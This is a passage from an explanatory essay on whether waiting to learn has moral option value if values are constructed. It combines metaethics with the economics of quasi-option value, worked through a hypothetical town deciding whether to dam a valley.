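# Is there anything to learn by waiting if moral values are constructed rather than discovered?

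## The question: what could waiting teach if values are made?

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open because the chooser may learn something before making it. It is the usual argument for delaying irreversible choices, and people have applied it to dams, endangered species and, more recently, the pace of advanced AI development. The argument assumes that there is something to learn, which is rarely in doubt for ordinary facts. It is in doubt for moral values because many philosophers think people make them rather than find them, and it isn't obvious what anyone could learn about something that doesn't exist until they make it.

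Suppose a town can dam a river valley this year or leave it alone and let a later council decide in ten years. The dam would bring cheap electricity, but it would also drown a meadow, a stand of old trees and a snail that may live nowhere else. The town can still build the dam if it waits. If it builds now, it can drain the reservoir one day, but the trees and the snail will not come back. So what the town learns can help save them only if it learns it before flooding the valley. Waiting would mean ten years without the dam's electricity, which is a real loss and may be a large one.

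Economists call this gain quasi-option value, an idea that goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work by Henry in the same year. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. A town that is unsure about a valley it could not get back once lost gains nothing of this kind by waiting if it will know no more in ten years than it does today.

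Much of what the town might learn by waiting is factual, such as how fast the reservoir would silt up or whether the snail also lives in the next valley. But people who advise waiting often also think that the residents may come to see the valley differently, and that a later council could be wiser about what a wild place is worth. The gain from that kind of learning, if there is any, is called moral option value.

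### The argument against moral option value

The puzzle fits into three lines.

1. Waiting has option value only if information that bears on the choice may arrive in the meantime.
2. If people construct their values, there is no moral truth for them to be informed about.
3. So if people construct their values, waiting has no moral option value.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, which has some plausibility. Someone who does not believe in ghosts cannot sensibly hope that further study will correct his opinions about what ghosts are like, and someone who does not believe in moral facts seems to be in the same position about the valley. He may expect his opinions to change, but he seems to have no grounds for calling the change an improvement. Realists raise the same worry about history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's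 *Moral Realism* (2005), part of what is at stake in the debate is whether anyone can make sense of moral progress without some authoritative standard that people might come to know.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what it means to construct a value, and on what else a person could be informed about.

### Four positions on the valley

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values. A realist can believe that the town ought to keep the valley much as she believes that there is limestone under the meadow. On her view, every resident could vote for the dam and be mistaken. Another realist might think that the town ought to build it, since realism implies that there is a right answer but not which answer is right. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin (2019), in *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?*, define realism by three theses: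 moral claims state propositions, some of those propositions are true, and their truth is independent of what anyone values. Some philosophers use the word more loosely and drop the third thesis. That thesis is the one that matters for the puzzle, because people could agree for centuries and still be ignorant of a truth that doesn't depend on what they think.

Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* lists three forms: moral judgments do not aim at truth, they aim at truth but are never true, or there are moral facts but they are not objective. Error theorists hold the second view. They think it is untrue that the town has a duty to keep the valley, and also untrue that it has a duty to flood it. The puzzle concerns philosophers who say that people make moral truths, which error theorists do not say.

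Constructivism is the view that moral truths are made by, or follow from, the standpoint of those who hold values. In a common version, which Schwenkenbecher and Rubin describe, a resident who judges that damming the valley is wrong believes that she would accept norms forbidding it if her beliefs and values were in reflective equilibrium. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. Constructivists disagree about whether everyone would arrive at the same moral requirements. Those who follow Kant think that the standpoint of any rational agent leads to the same ones, so if reason requires the town to spare the valley, it requires this of the dam's promoters too. Humean constructivists, of whom the philosopher Sharon Street is the best known, think that a person's reasons depend on the values she happens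 to start from. A promoter who is perfectly consistent and cares about nothing in the valley may then have no reason to spare it, even if his neighbour has a strong one.

Even classing these views as anti-realist is contentious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), John Rawls, who brought the term "constructivism" into moral theory in 1980, meant it as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. The entry also notes critics' objection that Street's view cannot account for moral improvement, which bears directly on whether waiting could teach us anything.

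Expressivism is the view that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe facts. Someone who dislikes a dam can announce the dislike, which is a report and could be false, or can boo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that simple expressivists think moral language works more like the booing. For more elaborate expressivists, a resident who says that the town ought to keep the valley is expressing her acceptance of norms that require keeping it. She means to act on those norms, urges others to do the same, and disapproves of those who don't.

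Schwenkenbecher and Rubin, drawing on the philosopher Simon Blackburn, argue that an expressivist can hold that the valley would still matter if people stopped caring about it. To say that it would stop mattering is to make a moral claim, and a lover of the valley will reject that claim because she accepts norms that call for protecting it whether or not anybody cares. They think constructivists can say something similar, as long as the norms that people would accept in reflective equilibrium call for valuing nature unconditionally. So neither group has to agree that the valley's worth depends on local opinion, and a crude version of premise 2, on which the town's current opinion determines what is right, misdescribes both of them.

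### What there might be to learn

Leaving metaethics aside for a moment, a resident who waits ten years could end up knowing more about any of these:

- The consequences of building or not building, such as the price of power or the fate of the snail. Realists and anti-realists alike can accept that the town may learn these.
- What her present values imply. She already cares about certain things and has not worked out what follows from them for this valley.
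- What she would value on reflection, with full information and time to think. Philosophers call these her idealized values.
- Values that she does not yet have and will come to have during the ten years.
- Moral facts that hold independently of anyone's values, if there are any.

Working out what present values imply is harder than it sounds. Suppose the dam's builders offer to recreate the meadow elsewhere, plant for plant. Some residents would accept and others would feel cheated, and a resident may not know how she would react until she considers the offer. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin give the parallel case of a Van Gogh beside a perfect replica. The two paintings share every intrinsic property, so anyone who values the original more must value it partly for its history. A resident who refuses the copied meadow learns that she cared about the valley being untouched as well as about its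 plants. She has not acquired a new value or discovered a moral fact beyond her own commitments, but what she learned could decide her vote.

Idealized values go further, because they may differ from anything that she now endorses. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the closing essay in a series that argues for anti-realism, presents them as an answer to what an anti-realist can be right or wrong about. A person can be mistaken about what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed, and she can reduce her uncertainty by thinking. The same essay warns that her values may be under-defined, meaning that even all the facts about her do not determine a unique answer.

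Realism doesn't guarantee that the town will learn anything by waiting. If moral facts are objective, everyone can be wrong about them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism points out that wanting moral facts to be objective is in tension with wanting assured access to them. After a decade, the council might be no closer to the truth about valleys, if there is one. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin also cite a study suggesting that people who accept realism are less inclined to change their moral beliefs. If so, the people with the most to learn by waiting might also be the slowest to learn it. But this is one study, and people's beliefs about realism don't settle whether it is true.

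### Finding a taste and acquiring one

The values that a resident will form during the delay are the awkward item on the list, as an example from food shows. A woman eats coriander for the first time at thirty and finds that it tastes of soap. She has learned something about herself that was already true the day before, and a sister with the same palate could have warned her. The same woman found coffee bitter at fifteen, but she drank it anyway because her friends met in a café, and now she would hate to go without it.

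The coriander is a case of preference discovery, which means finding out something already true about what one values or would value. The coffee looks like preference formation, which means coming to value something that no earlier fact about oneself settled. Perhaps she always had a disposition to like coffee after enough cups and discovered it in the café. But if she would have grown just as fond of tea had her friends met over tea, she had that disposition too, and having both does not settle which drink she will love. A rough test is whether other, equally good routes would have led her to the same preference. They would have for coriander, but this is doubtful for coffee, and plenty of real tastes fall somewhere in between.

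The same two things can happen with the valley. One resident finally takes the walk she has put off for years and finds that the place doesn't move her, and it wouldn't have at any earlier time either. Another goes there every Sunday to walk his dog, and after ten years he can't bear the thought of the reservoir. If the town had built the dam, he might have spent those Sundays in a boat and grown equally attached to the lake. After the ten years, both will say they have come to see what the valley is worth, and it may be hard even for them to tell which one found something out.

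Formal models do not separate the cases either. In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) describe a chooser who is unsure how valuable her options are. She has a set of possible valuations, each assigning a number to every option, and gives each valuation a probability of being correct. They set aside whether this uncertainty is about real or constructed facts, and hold that it makes sense under many metaethical views. They also note that it formally resembles uncertainty about who one will turn out to be or what one will value. So a council could put a 60% probability on a valuation that ranks the valley far above the dam, and its calculations would be the same whether the 60% is its confidence that the valuation is already right or its forecast that the residents will one day hold it.

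### Two readings of the second premise

"Moral truth" in premise 2 could refer to more than one item on the list. If it means a truth that holds whatever anyone values, a constructivist accepts the premise, which is little more than a statement of her view. But the conclusion does not yet follow, because the town might still learn what its residents' values imply or what they would value on reflection, and on her account this is information about what the town ought to do. The argument also needs the premise that only truths independent of all valuing count as moral information, and she has been given no reason to accept it.

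Suppose instead that "moral truth" covers any truth about what the town ought to do, whatever its source. The conclusion is then much easier to reach, but constructivists will deny the premise. Mitchell (2023), in the doctoral thesis *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, defends a Humean constructivism on which agents construct truths about their moral reasons rather than discover them. He counts it as a strength of the view that people can be badly wrong about those reasons. The construction starts from a person's evaluations and the non-moral facts that bear on them, and she can be ignorant of the facts or muddled about the evaluations. Some expressivists adopt a minimal account of truth, on which calling a moral claim true adds nothing to making it. They can say it is true that the town ought to keep the valley without becoming realists, though their critics doubt that they are entitled to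 say so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism notes that a diamond consists of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but that its being worth $1000 depends on what people think. People can still learn a price that people made. The heir to a ring, for example, may not know what it is worth and pay an appraiser to find out. The comparison has a limit that matters for the valley. If nobody has ever bought or sold a stone of that kind, and buyers have not made up their minds about it, there may be no price for the appraiser to find. Waiting until the first sale would then tell the heir the price only because the sale had set it.

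Some of what the residents will care about in ten years may not have formed yet. Unlike the present council, the later one will know what the residents have come to value by then. It is unclear whether this counts as information in the sense of premise 1, because if the values have yet to form, the present council is ignorant only of how they will turn out.

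## How waiting gains value from information

Waiting is worthwhile only if useful information may arrive. This rule follows from a short calculation that economists first made about real rivers. Costello and Kolstad's *Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (2015) traces the idea partly to a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. Cost-benefit analysis gave the dam a positive expected net benefit, even with an allowance for uncertainty. The analysis took no account of the fact that the wild river would be gone for centuries, which some economists thought was a mistake. Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified the cost it had left out.

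### The valley in numbers

Suppose that building the town's dam now yields 1 unit of benefit over the next ten years and 6 units after that, or 7 in all. An untouched valley yields nothing extra in the first ten years. What it is worth after that is uncertain: either 10 or 0, with equal chances. (The numbers are invented, and only the differences between them matter.)

If the town had to choose today between building and keeping the valley forever, it would build, because 7 is more than the 5 it can expect from the valley. Now suppose it can put off the choice for ten years, losing the early unit. If it learns nothing in that time, it will still build, because 6 is more than 5, but it would have done better to build at once. If it learns what the valley is worth before it has to choose, it will keep the valley if it is worth 10 and flood it if it is worth 0. It then gets 10 half the time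 and 6 half the time, for an average of 8.

So information adds an option value of 2 to waiting. The net gain over building now is 1, because the town goes without the early electricity.

### The general formula

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general case in two periods. The variable d₁ is 1 if the town builds in period 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and d₂ is the same for period 2. Building is irreversible, so if the town builds in period 1, it has nothing left to decide in period 2. B₁(d₁) is the benefit in period 1, net of environmental costs. B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) is the present value of the benefit in period 2, which depends on a quantity θ that the town doesn't know at the start. E stands for expected value, the average over the possible values of θ weighted by their probabilities.

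A town that builds now can expect

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

A town that waits, and learns θ before it chooses again, can expect

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

A town that waits but never learns θ can expect

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The two expressions for waiting differ only in the order of E and max. The town that learns θ picks the better option for each value of θ, and its expected benefit is the average of those best results. The town that doesn't learn θ has to average first and then pick one option for all cases. Option value (OV) is the difference:

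OV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

For the valley this is 8 − 6 = 2.

Option value is never negative. Fisher derives this from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about convex functions, but there is a simpler argument. A town that will learn θ can always ignore what it learns and do whatever the uninformed town would have done, so it cannot expect to do worse. More formally, the larger of the two payoffs is at least B₂(0, θ) and at least B₂(1, θ) for every θ, so its average is at least E[B₂(0, θ)] and at least E[B₂(1, θ)], and therefore at least the larger of those two averages. Option value is zero when one choice is best for every θ. If the untouched valley were worth either 5 or 0, the town would build in both cases and would lose nothing by not knowing which was true.

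The value of waiting here doesn't depend on the town disliking risk. Fisher contrasts it with an older concept, confusingly also called option value, that depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

### What the 2 measures

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. He interprets option value as a conditional value of information, which is the value of learning θ given that the town has not built, and Fisher adopts this interpretation.

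Suppose a biologist offers, for a fee, to determine within ten years what the valley is worth. If the town has already committed to waiting, it should pay her up to 2, because it expects 8 with her help and 6 without. If it is still free to build now, it expects 7 without her, so it should pay no more than 1. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove that information is always worth at least as much conditional on waiting as it is unconditionally. They also suggest that economists could measure option value by asking planners what they would pay for information about future benefits that arrives before their next decision, assuming they do not develop now.

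The literature has sometimes treated these quantities as the same. In finance, Dixit and Pindyck define option value as the gain from being able to postpone an investment, and Fisher argued that this was the same as the environmental option value. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that Mensink and Requate found an error in his argument, which he conceded. The two values differ in the valley example, where being able to postpone raises the town's best expected result from 7 to 8, a gain of 1, while the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense is 2. Fisher's proof cancels the first-period terms, which is valid only if the town would wait with or without the information, but this town would build without it. The OECD's formula for quasi-option value also gives 1 here, so "quasi-option value" can refer to either number.

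Under the rule in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), the town should wait if the quasi-option value plus the simple option value exceeds the net present value of building now rather than never. The simple option value is the value of being able to build later rather than never, with no learning. For the valley, the quasi-option value is 2, the simple option value is 6 − 5 = 1, and the net present value is 7 − 5 = 2. Since 2 + 1 exceeds 2, the town should wait, for a net gain of 1.

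Fisher and Hanemann work through a partly hypothetical case with larger stakes. In the 1970s a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, turned up a wild perennial relative of corn that is immune to several major corn viruses. They ask what preserving its habitat would have been worth just before the discovery. They assume a 25% chance that preservation brings any benefit and a 90% chance that development does. The expected later benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, so preservation looks much worse on averages alone. The option value is still $0.328 billion. A planner who accepts their assumptions should preserve the land unless development's immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

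This doesn't show that option value is usually decisive. The OECD found few estimates of option value for real environmental decisions. It describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world.

### Good's theorem

Philosophers reached the same inequality from a question about evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces that question through the twentieth century. In 1957 A. J. Ayer imagined a bettor calculating the chances of a horse called Eclipse. She could use only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or that fact and many others. Both calculations may be correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why she should prefer to bet on the one that uses more.

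I. J. Good answered him in a three-page note in 1967. His theorem concerns a person who chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good its possible outcomes are for her, weighted by their probabilities. If she can make a free observation before choosing, she can expect to do at least as well as by choosing at once, and better if the observation might change her choice. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s that he never published.

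The proof fits in a small table. Suppose the town has already decided to wait, and the biologist's report has a 90% chance of being right. Each entry in the table is the chance of getting a given report multiplied by the expected payoff if the town gets it.

| | Report favours the valley | Report favours the dam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the valley | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Build in ten years | 3 | 3 | 6 |

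A town that chooses before the report must pick one row, and the better row is worth 6. A town that reads the report first can take the larger entry in each column, which gives 4.5 + 3 = 7.5. In any such table, the largest entries of the columns add up to at least as much as any single row.

The theorem's conditions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*, will matter later, when the thing to be learned is a value. The observation must cost nothing and must not change the state of the world or the acts available. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The person must also expect to revise her probabilities by the standard rule, called conditionalization, because someone who expects to be unable to believe the result has no reason to want it. Finally, she must expect to choose the best act given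 her revised probabilities.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds that knowing something can spoil an option a person is considering. A reader who enjoys suspense has good reason not to look up the villain before deciding whether to read a crime novel. A resident who loves the valley partly because nobody has surveyed it has a similar reason to send the biologist away.

The town's case does not meet the condition that waiting loses nothing, because the town would lose the early unit of benefit. Good's theorem therefore guarantees that 8 is at least 6, but not that 8 is more than 7.

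Skyrms also shows that the theorem doesn't require an observation. It still holds for a person who expects only to think something over, or perhaps to have a moment of insight, if she regards the coming change in her beliefs as learning. He defines this as a kind of trust in her later beliefs: supposing that she will end up 90% confident of something, she must now be 90% confident of it. A resident who is evenly split on whether the valley is worth 10 can meet this condition if she thinks reflection is equally likely to move her to 90% or to 10%. But if she expects ten years of the dam company's advertising to bring her down to 10% whatever the truth is, she can't meet it, and the theorem gives her no reason to wait for her later opinion.

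### How good the information has to be

Few reports are certain to be right. Suppose the biologist's report is right with probability a, whatever the truth is, and that a is at least 0.5. After a favourable report, the town can expect 10a from keeping the valley, so it will keep the valley only if 10a is more than the 6 it would get from building. If a is 0.6 or less, the town will therefore build whatever she reports, and waiting yields 6, the same as if it had never hired her.

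If a exceeds 0.6, the town keeps the valley after a favourable report and builds after an unfavourable one. Each report has a probability of one half, so waiting yields ½ × 10a + ½ × 6, or 5a + 3.

| Accuracy of the report (a) | Waiting yields | Option value | Gain over building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

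Waiting is better than building now only when the report is right more than 80% of the time. If it is right between 60% and 80% of the time, the report would change what the town does after waiting, but building now is still the better choice.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, respond to A. Myrick Freeman, who had doubted that option value is always positive. They think he confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also point out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong. Irreversibility makes an action less attractive, but the effect may be too small to change the decision. One way to get the decision right is to treat option value as a tax on building now. The town would get 6 by waiting uninformed and 7 by building, but a tax of 2 reduces the 7 to 5, so it waits.

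### When delay is worth it

Delay is worthwhile for the valley if four conditions hold. Two of them are that information arrives and that it can change the choice. If no information arrives, the town is left with 6 instead of 7. A report that is right 55% of the time can't change the choice.

Information makes waiting more valuable only if the choice is still open when the information comes. Suppose there is a probability q that a regional authority will flood the valley during the ten years, whatever the town thinks, in which case the town gets the later 6 but not the early 1. Waiting for a perfect report is then worth 8 − 2q. If q is above one half, the town should build now, even though nothing about the valley or the biologist has changed. The case for delay therefore depends on more than the quality of the research.

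Finally, the information must be worth more than the delay costs. If the early electricity were worth 2.5 instead of 1, building now would yield 8.5 and the town should go ahead, although the option value would still be 2. Costello and Kolstad study the opposite extreme, a mine where the price of ore rises so that waiting costs a typical owner nothing. Any uncertainty about environmental damage that will clear up in time is then enough to make her wait.

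### Information that comes only from acting

So far the town has learned θ whether or not it built anything. In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Sometimes, though, information comes only through development. An oil company, for example, will probably have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil in commercial quantities off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that the case for some development is stronger in such situations.

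The value of waiting then depends on how much development it takes to learn what the valley is worth. Suppose the town can find out only by flooding one corner of it, at a cost of c. That yields 8 − c. If c is less than 1, this beats both building the whole dam now and leaving the valley alone for ten years and learning nothing, which yields 6. But if the town has to flood the entire valley to find out, it learns the answer too late to use it.

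Learning by acting can therefore be a reason for a small trial without being a reason for the full project. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano study decisions in which the chance of getting information depends on how much is developed. They find that if information may also arrive from outside the project, the prospect of testing can lead a decision maker to preserve more now, because testing often favours only partial development.

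Fisher and Hanemann think that independent learning is more common in disputes over wild land, because the doubt there usually concerns what preservation is worth, and biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without destroying its habitat. This seems right for the snail, but it is less clear for a resident who wants to know whether she would miss the meadow, since she may not be able to tell until it is gone.

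### Delay that cannot be undone either

In the valley example, waiting means losing ten years of electricity but keeps every other option open. The OECD uses climate policy to show how waiting can close off options. Postponing expensive cuts in emissions avoids unrecoverable spending on measures that may prove unnecessary, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and that warming is hard to reverse.

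Suppose that while the town waits it burns coal, and the smoke kills an old wood on the other side of the hill. If the wood is worth 1.5, waiting yields 6.5 and the town should build. If nobody yet knows what the wood is worth, building now also has option value, because it keeps open the choice of whether to save the wood. The chance to learn about the wood is then a reason to build, to be weighed against the chance to learn about the valley by waiting. The fact that one of the choices is irreversible no longer settles which is more cautious.

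### When there are choices in between

Fisher and Hanemann prove that the prospect of learning favours keeping options open when the choice is between no development and full development, but say that they cannot prove this in general. Hanemann also notes that some of his conclusions need modifying when development can be partial. Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) is an early treatment of the general question.

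In a variant of the valley example, the prospect of learning can lead a town to give up some flexibility. This time keeping the valley is worth 5 for certain, but demand for electricity is equally likely to stay low or grow. A small reservoir is worth 8 if demand stays low and 0 if it grows. A large one is worth 0 if demand stays low and 8 if it grows. The town can enlarge a small reservoir later but cannot shrink a large one, and starting either one now adds 0.5.

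If the town will never learn more about demand, it should leave the valley alone, because it can count on 5 that way, against 4.5 from either reservoir. Now suppose it will learn about demand in ten years. If it waits, it will then build the right reservoir and get 8. If it builds the small one now, it can still enlarge it when demand turns out high, so it gets 8 plus the early 0.5. The town should therefore flood part of the valley today, because it expects to learn more and no longer needs the untouched valley as a hedge.

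This can't happen in the original example, because a town that has built the dam has nothing left to decide and so gains nothing from learning θ. Once partial commitments are possible, information can be useful before or after a commitment, and it could be more valuable at either point.

### What θ can stand for

The derivation requires only that θ has several possible values, that the town can assign probabilities to them, and that the payoffs depend on which value is actual. Traeger's examples include the value of an ecosystem, the importance of a climate function and the cost of a rise in temperature. Only the last two are things a scientist could measure.

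In one application, θ is partly a fact about the people choosing. The OECD describes a survey about improving the water at Clear Lake, Iowa. In it, 158 people said, in effect, what they would pay to have the improvement now rather than a year later, when they would know more about what it was worth to them. The amount they seemed to want for giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of what they would pay on average. The sample is small, but the calculation worked with a θ of this kind.

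The formula, like Dietrich and Jabarian's probabilities, works the same whether θ is the number of snails in the next valley or a fondness for the place that the residents will have acquired by then. But the present council chose the payoffs of 10 and 0, and the result gives it a reason to wait only if those payoffs measure something it has reason to care about now. That is harder to accept for a fondness that nobody has yet than for snails.

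## What can be learned while values stay fixed

Even if nobody's values change, the town can learn about the dam's consequences and about what its residents' present values imply. The town has more to learn when more of the dispute comes from mistaken beliefs and when residents understand less about what they care about.

### Learning about consequences

A resident wants a dam built because she expects it to bring jobs, and she wants the jobs because they would let her children stay in the town. Her support for the dam is a derived value, meaning that it depends on a belief about the dam's effects. Wanting her children nearby may be a basic value, one she holds for its own sake and would keep whatever she learned about dams. If a study of other towns shows that the builders bring their own crews and leave when the work is done, she loses her reason to support the dam, although she still wants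 her children nearby.

Anti-realists can be mistaken about the means to an end as easily as realists can. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) retells an example from Sharon Street, the Humean constructivist. An organism values only its own survival. On Street's view, nothing makes that value correct or incorrect, because the organism has no other values to judge it by. The organism comes across a plant without knowing that it is poisonous. Street holds that it has a reason not to eat the plant, while an organism that valued only its own death would have a reason to eat it. An error theorist would reject the talk of reasons but could still agree that eating the plant would kill an organism that wants to live.

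Mistakes of this kind could decide the town's vote. Suppose 55 of 100 voters favour the dam, 20 of them only for the jobs. If the study convinces those 20 that there will be no jobs, the dam loses by 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed what they ultimately care about.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, an early expressivist, drew a distinction in *Ethics and Language* (1944) that shows what such studies can settle. Neighbours who argue about whether the snail also lives in the next valley disagree in belief, and a biologist can settle the question. If they agree that the dam will wipe out the snail but only one of them minds, they disagree in attitude. Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually involve both, and that factual inquiry can resolve them only to the extent that the attitudes depend on the beliefs. The town would then want to know how much of its dispute would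 remain once everyone agreed on the facts.

Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, looked for a real moral dispute that would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), a study of the moral views of the Hopi people of Arizona, he reported that Hopi children sometimes caught small birds and played with them on strings. The play was rough and the birds often died, but the adults did not object. Many other Americans would have, so Brandt looked for a difference in belief that would explain this, such as the Hopi thinking that birds feel no pain or that birds who suffer are rewarded after death. He found none, and the Hopi seemed to regard animals as closely akin to people. He concluded that the two groups differed in their basic attitude to the suffering of animals.

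If Brandt was right, no further facts about birds would end the disagreement, and waiting for such facts has no value to people who differ only in that way. But his evidence does not fully support that conclusion. He relied on informants, some of whom remarked on how hard his questions were, and he may have missed a belief that neither he nor they had put into words. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that a value is basic, because people would have to keep it through every possible discovery, and they can test it only against the discoveries they have thought of. A resident who has kept loving the valley through every report so far might still stop after the next one.

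Even if no fact would bring two people to agree, each may have something to learn, because she could be wrong about what her own attitudes commit her to.

### What a person's values imply

Street's theory explains how people can be wrong about their own reasons while their values stay fixed. She imagines Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. As Schwartz and Velasco (2018) explain in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Street thinks Ann does have a reason to buy one. On Street's view, a claim about someone's reasons is true because it follows from that person's evaluative standpoint, which is all of the person's values together with the facts that bear on them. Ann can fail to see what follows from her standpoint, just as a person can fail to see what follows from a set of axioms.

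Street explains what "follows" means here by starting with means and ends. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on her work, gives the example of someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and knows that she can do so only by plane. Street thinks she cannot also judge, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. If she claimed to, she would not be judging that she must get to Rome, much as a person with no children is not a parent. Street extends the point to facts that the traveller doesn't know. If the plane is the only way, she has a reason to board it even if she believes there is a fast train.

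The handout's objection is that this last step requires more than understanding what valuing is. If a mother judges that her son must get to Rome, then by her standards he has a reason to board the plane, but it does not follow that he has one. So Street has to assume that only a person's own judgments settle what reasons she has. This is a problem for Street because she claims to build her theory without assumptions about what matters. It is less of a problem for the idea that people can learn what their values imply. Ann can find out that a calculator would help her count even if Street is wrong about why that gives her a reason to buy one.

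Schwartz and Velasco make a different correction. When Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, and she ends by deciding to buy a calculator, not by drawing a conclusion about her reasons. They therefore propose that Ann ought to buy one if buying one follows from her plans and beliefs. They also allow for cases where no single option is required. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo could walk, hitchhike or take the bus, but she ought to drive if driving best serves her other wishes. The town's case is probably more like this one. It would be surprising if anybody's values strictly required a dam, but they may well be better served with one or without one.

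Ann and the organism are missing a fact, but people also go wrong by not noticing how their values bear on each other. Mitchell describes Hermann, who wants a much more equal society and also thinks it wrong to coerce people. He has never worked out that the equality he wants would mean, say, raising the top rate of tax from 45% to 75% and forcing landowners to sell much of their land. He is sure he has a reason to vote for the party that promises equality. But depending on the facts and on how strongly he holds each value, his own standards might give him a stronger reason to vote for its rival.

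Working this out need not end the conflict. Mitchell distinguishes a logical contradiction, such as judging the same act both wrong and not wrong, from a practical one. Someone who wants to protect the countryside and also to build affordable homes does not contradict herself, even if it turns out that the homes can only be built on fields. Mitchell thinks she then has reasons on both sides, perhaps of unequal weight. A resident who loves wild places and wants cheap electricity for her poorer neighbours is in the same position, and may be just as torn after thinking it through carefully.

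Street proposes that in such conflicts the more deeply held judgment wins, where depth depends on how strongly a person holds a judgment and how central it is to the rest of what she values. The handout applies this to Beth, who thinks she has conclusive reason both to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Few would doubt that she has more reason to leave it. But the rule is hard to apply in a case Greif raises, where one strong value conflicts with several weaker ones. He and the handout both argue that the rule doesn't follow from the idea of valuing. If they are right, a resident may face conflicts in which she cannot discover which of her values wins, because the answer depends on a rule she hasn't adopted.

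Greif also doubts that Street's theory can distinguish misjudging one's values from changing them. In Street's example, Alex enjoys smoking but also values his health, partly because of projects he plans for his seventies. According to Street, he may be underestimating how much his health matters to him. Greif then imagines that Alex understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and decides to smoke indefinitely. Either he is making a mistake by his own standards or his standards have changed, and Greif finds nothing in Street's theory to decide which. If Alex regrets the decision a week later without having learned any new fact, that looks like evidence of a mistake, but he could also have changed his mind twice. Greif accepts that his objection doesn't apply to mistakes due to misinformation, so those are the mistakes a constructivist can most safely hope to correct by waiting.

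### One's own utility as an unknown

Decision theorists began modeling uncertainty about one's own values decades before Street. London and Mohseni (2025) discuss two of these approaches in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. In papers from 1975 and 1979 on what they called adaptive utility, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot treated a person's utility as containing an unknown parameter that she learns about from evidence, as she might learn the bias of a coin.

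For example, a resident might think there is a 50% chance that she loves wild places. If she does, she has an 80% chance of enjoying any given walk in the valley, and if she doesn't, a 40% chance. After one enjoyable walk, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she loves wild places from 50% to 67%, and after a second to 80%. She can use this probability in the last section's calculations like any other θ. The method assumes that she either did or didn't love wild places before the first walk, and that walking doesn't change this.

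The philosopher Isaac Levi considered people who have several values and no settled way of weighing them, perhaps because they haven't had time to work one out or because no single correct trade-off exists. On his approach, a person considers every possible weighting of her values and rules out any option that is not best on at least one of them. If more than one option remains, she can use further values to choose among them.

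Suppose that the resident scores each option for prosperity and for wildness.

| Option | Prosperity | Wildness |
|---|---|---|
| Build the dam | 8 | 5 |
| Leave the valley alone | 3 | 9 |
| Put a wind farm on the meadow | 4 | 4 |

The dam is best if she gives prosperity more than four ninths of the weight, and leaving the valley alone is best if she gives it less. The wind farm is never best, so she can reject it without deciding how much prosperity matters. Waiting could help her choose between the other two, depending on why she has no weighting. If she has been too busy to find one, she might find it in ten years. If no correct weighting exists, waiting will not reveal one, although she might still look for an option that makes a weighting unnecessary.

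### Splitting an option before choosing it

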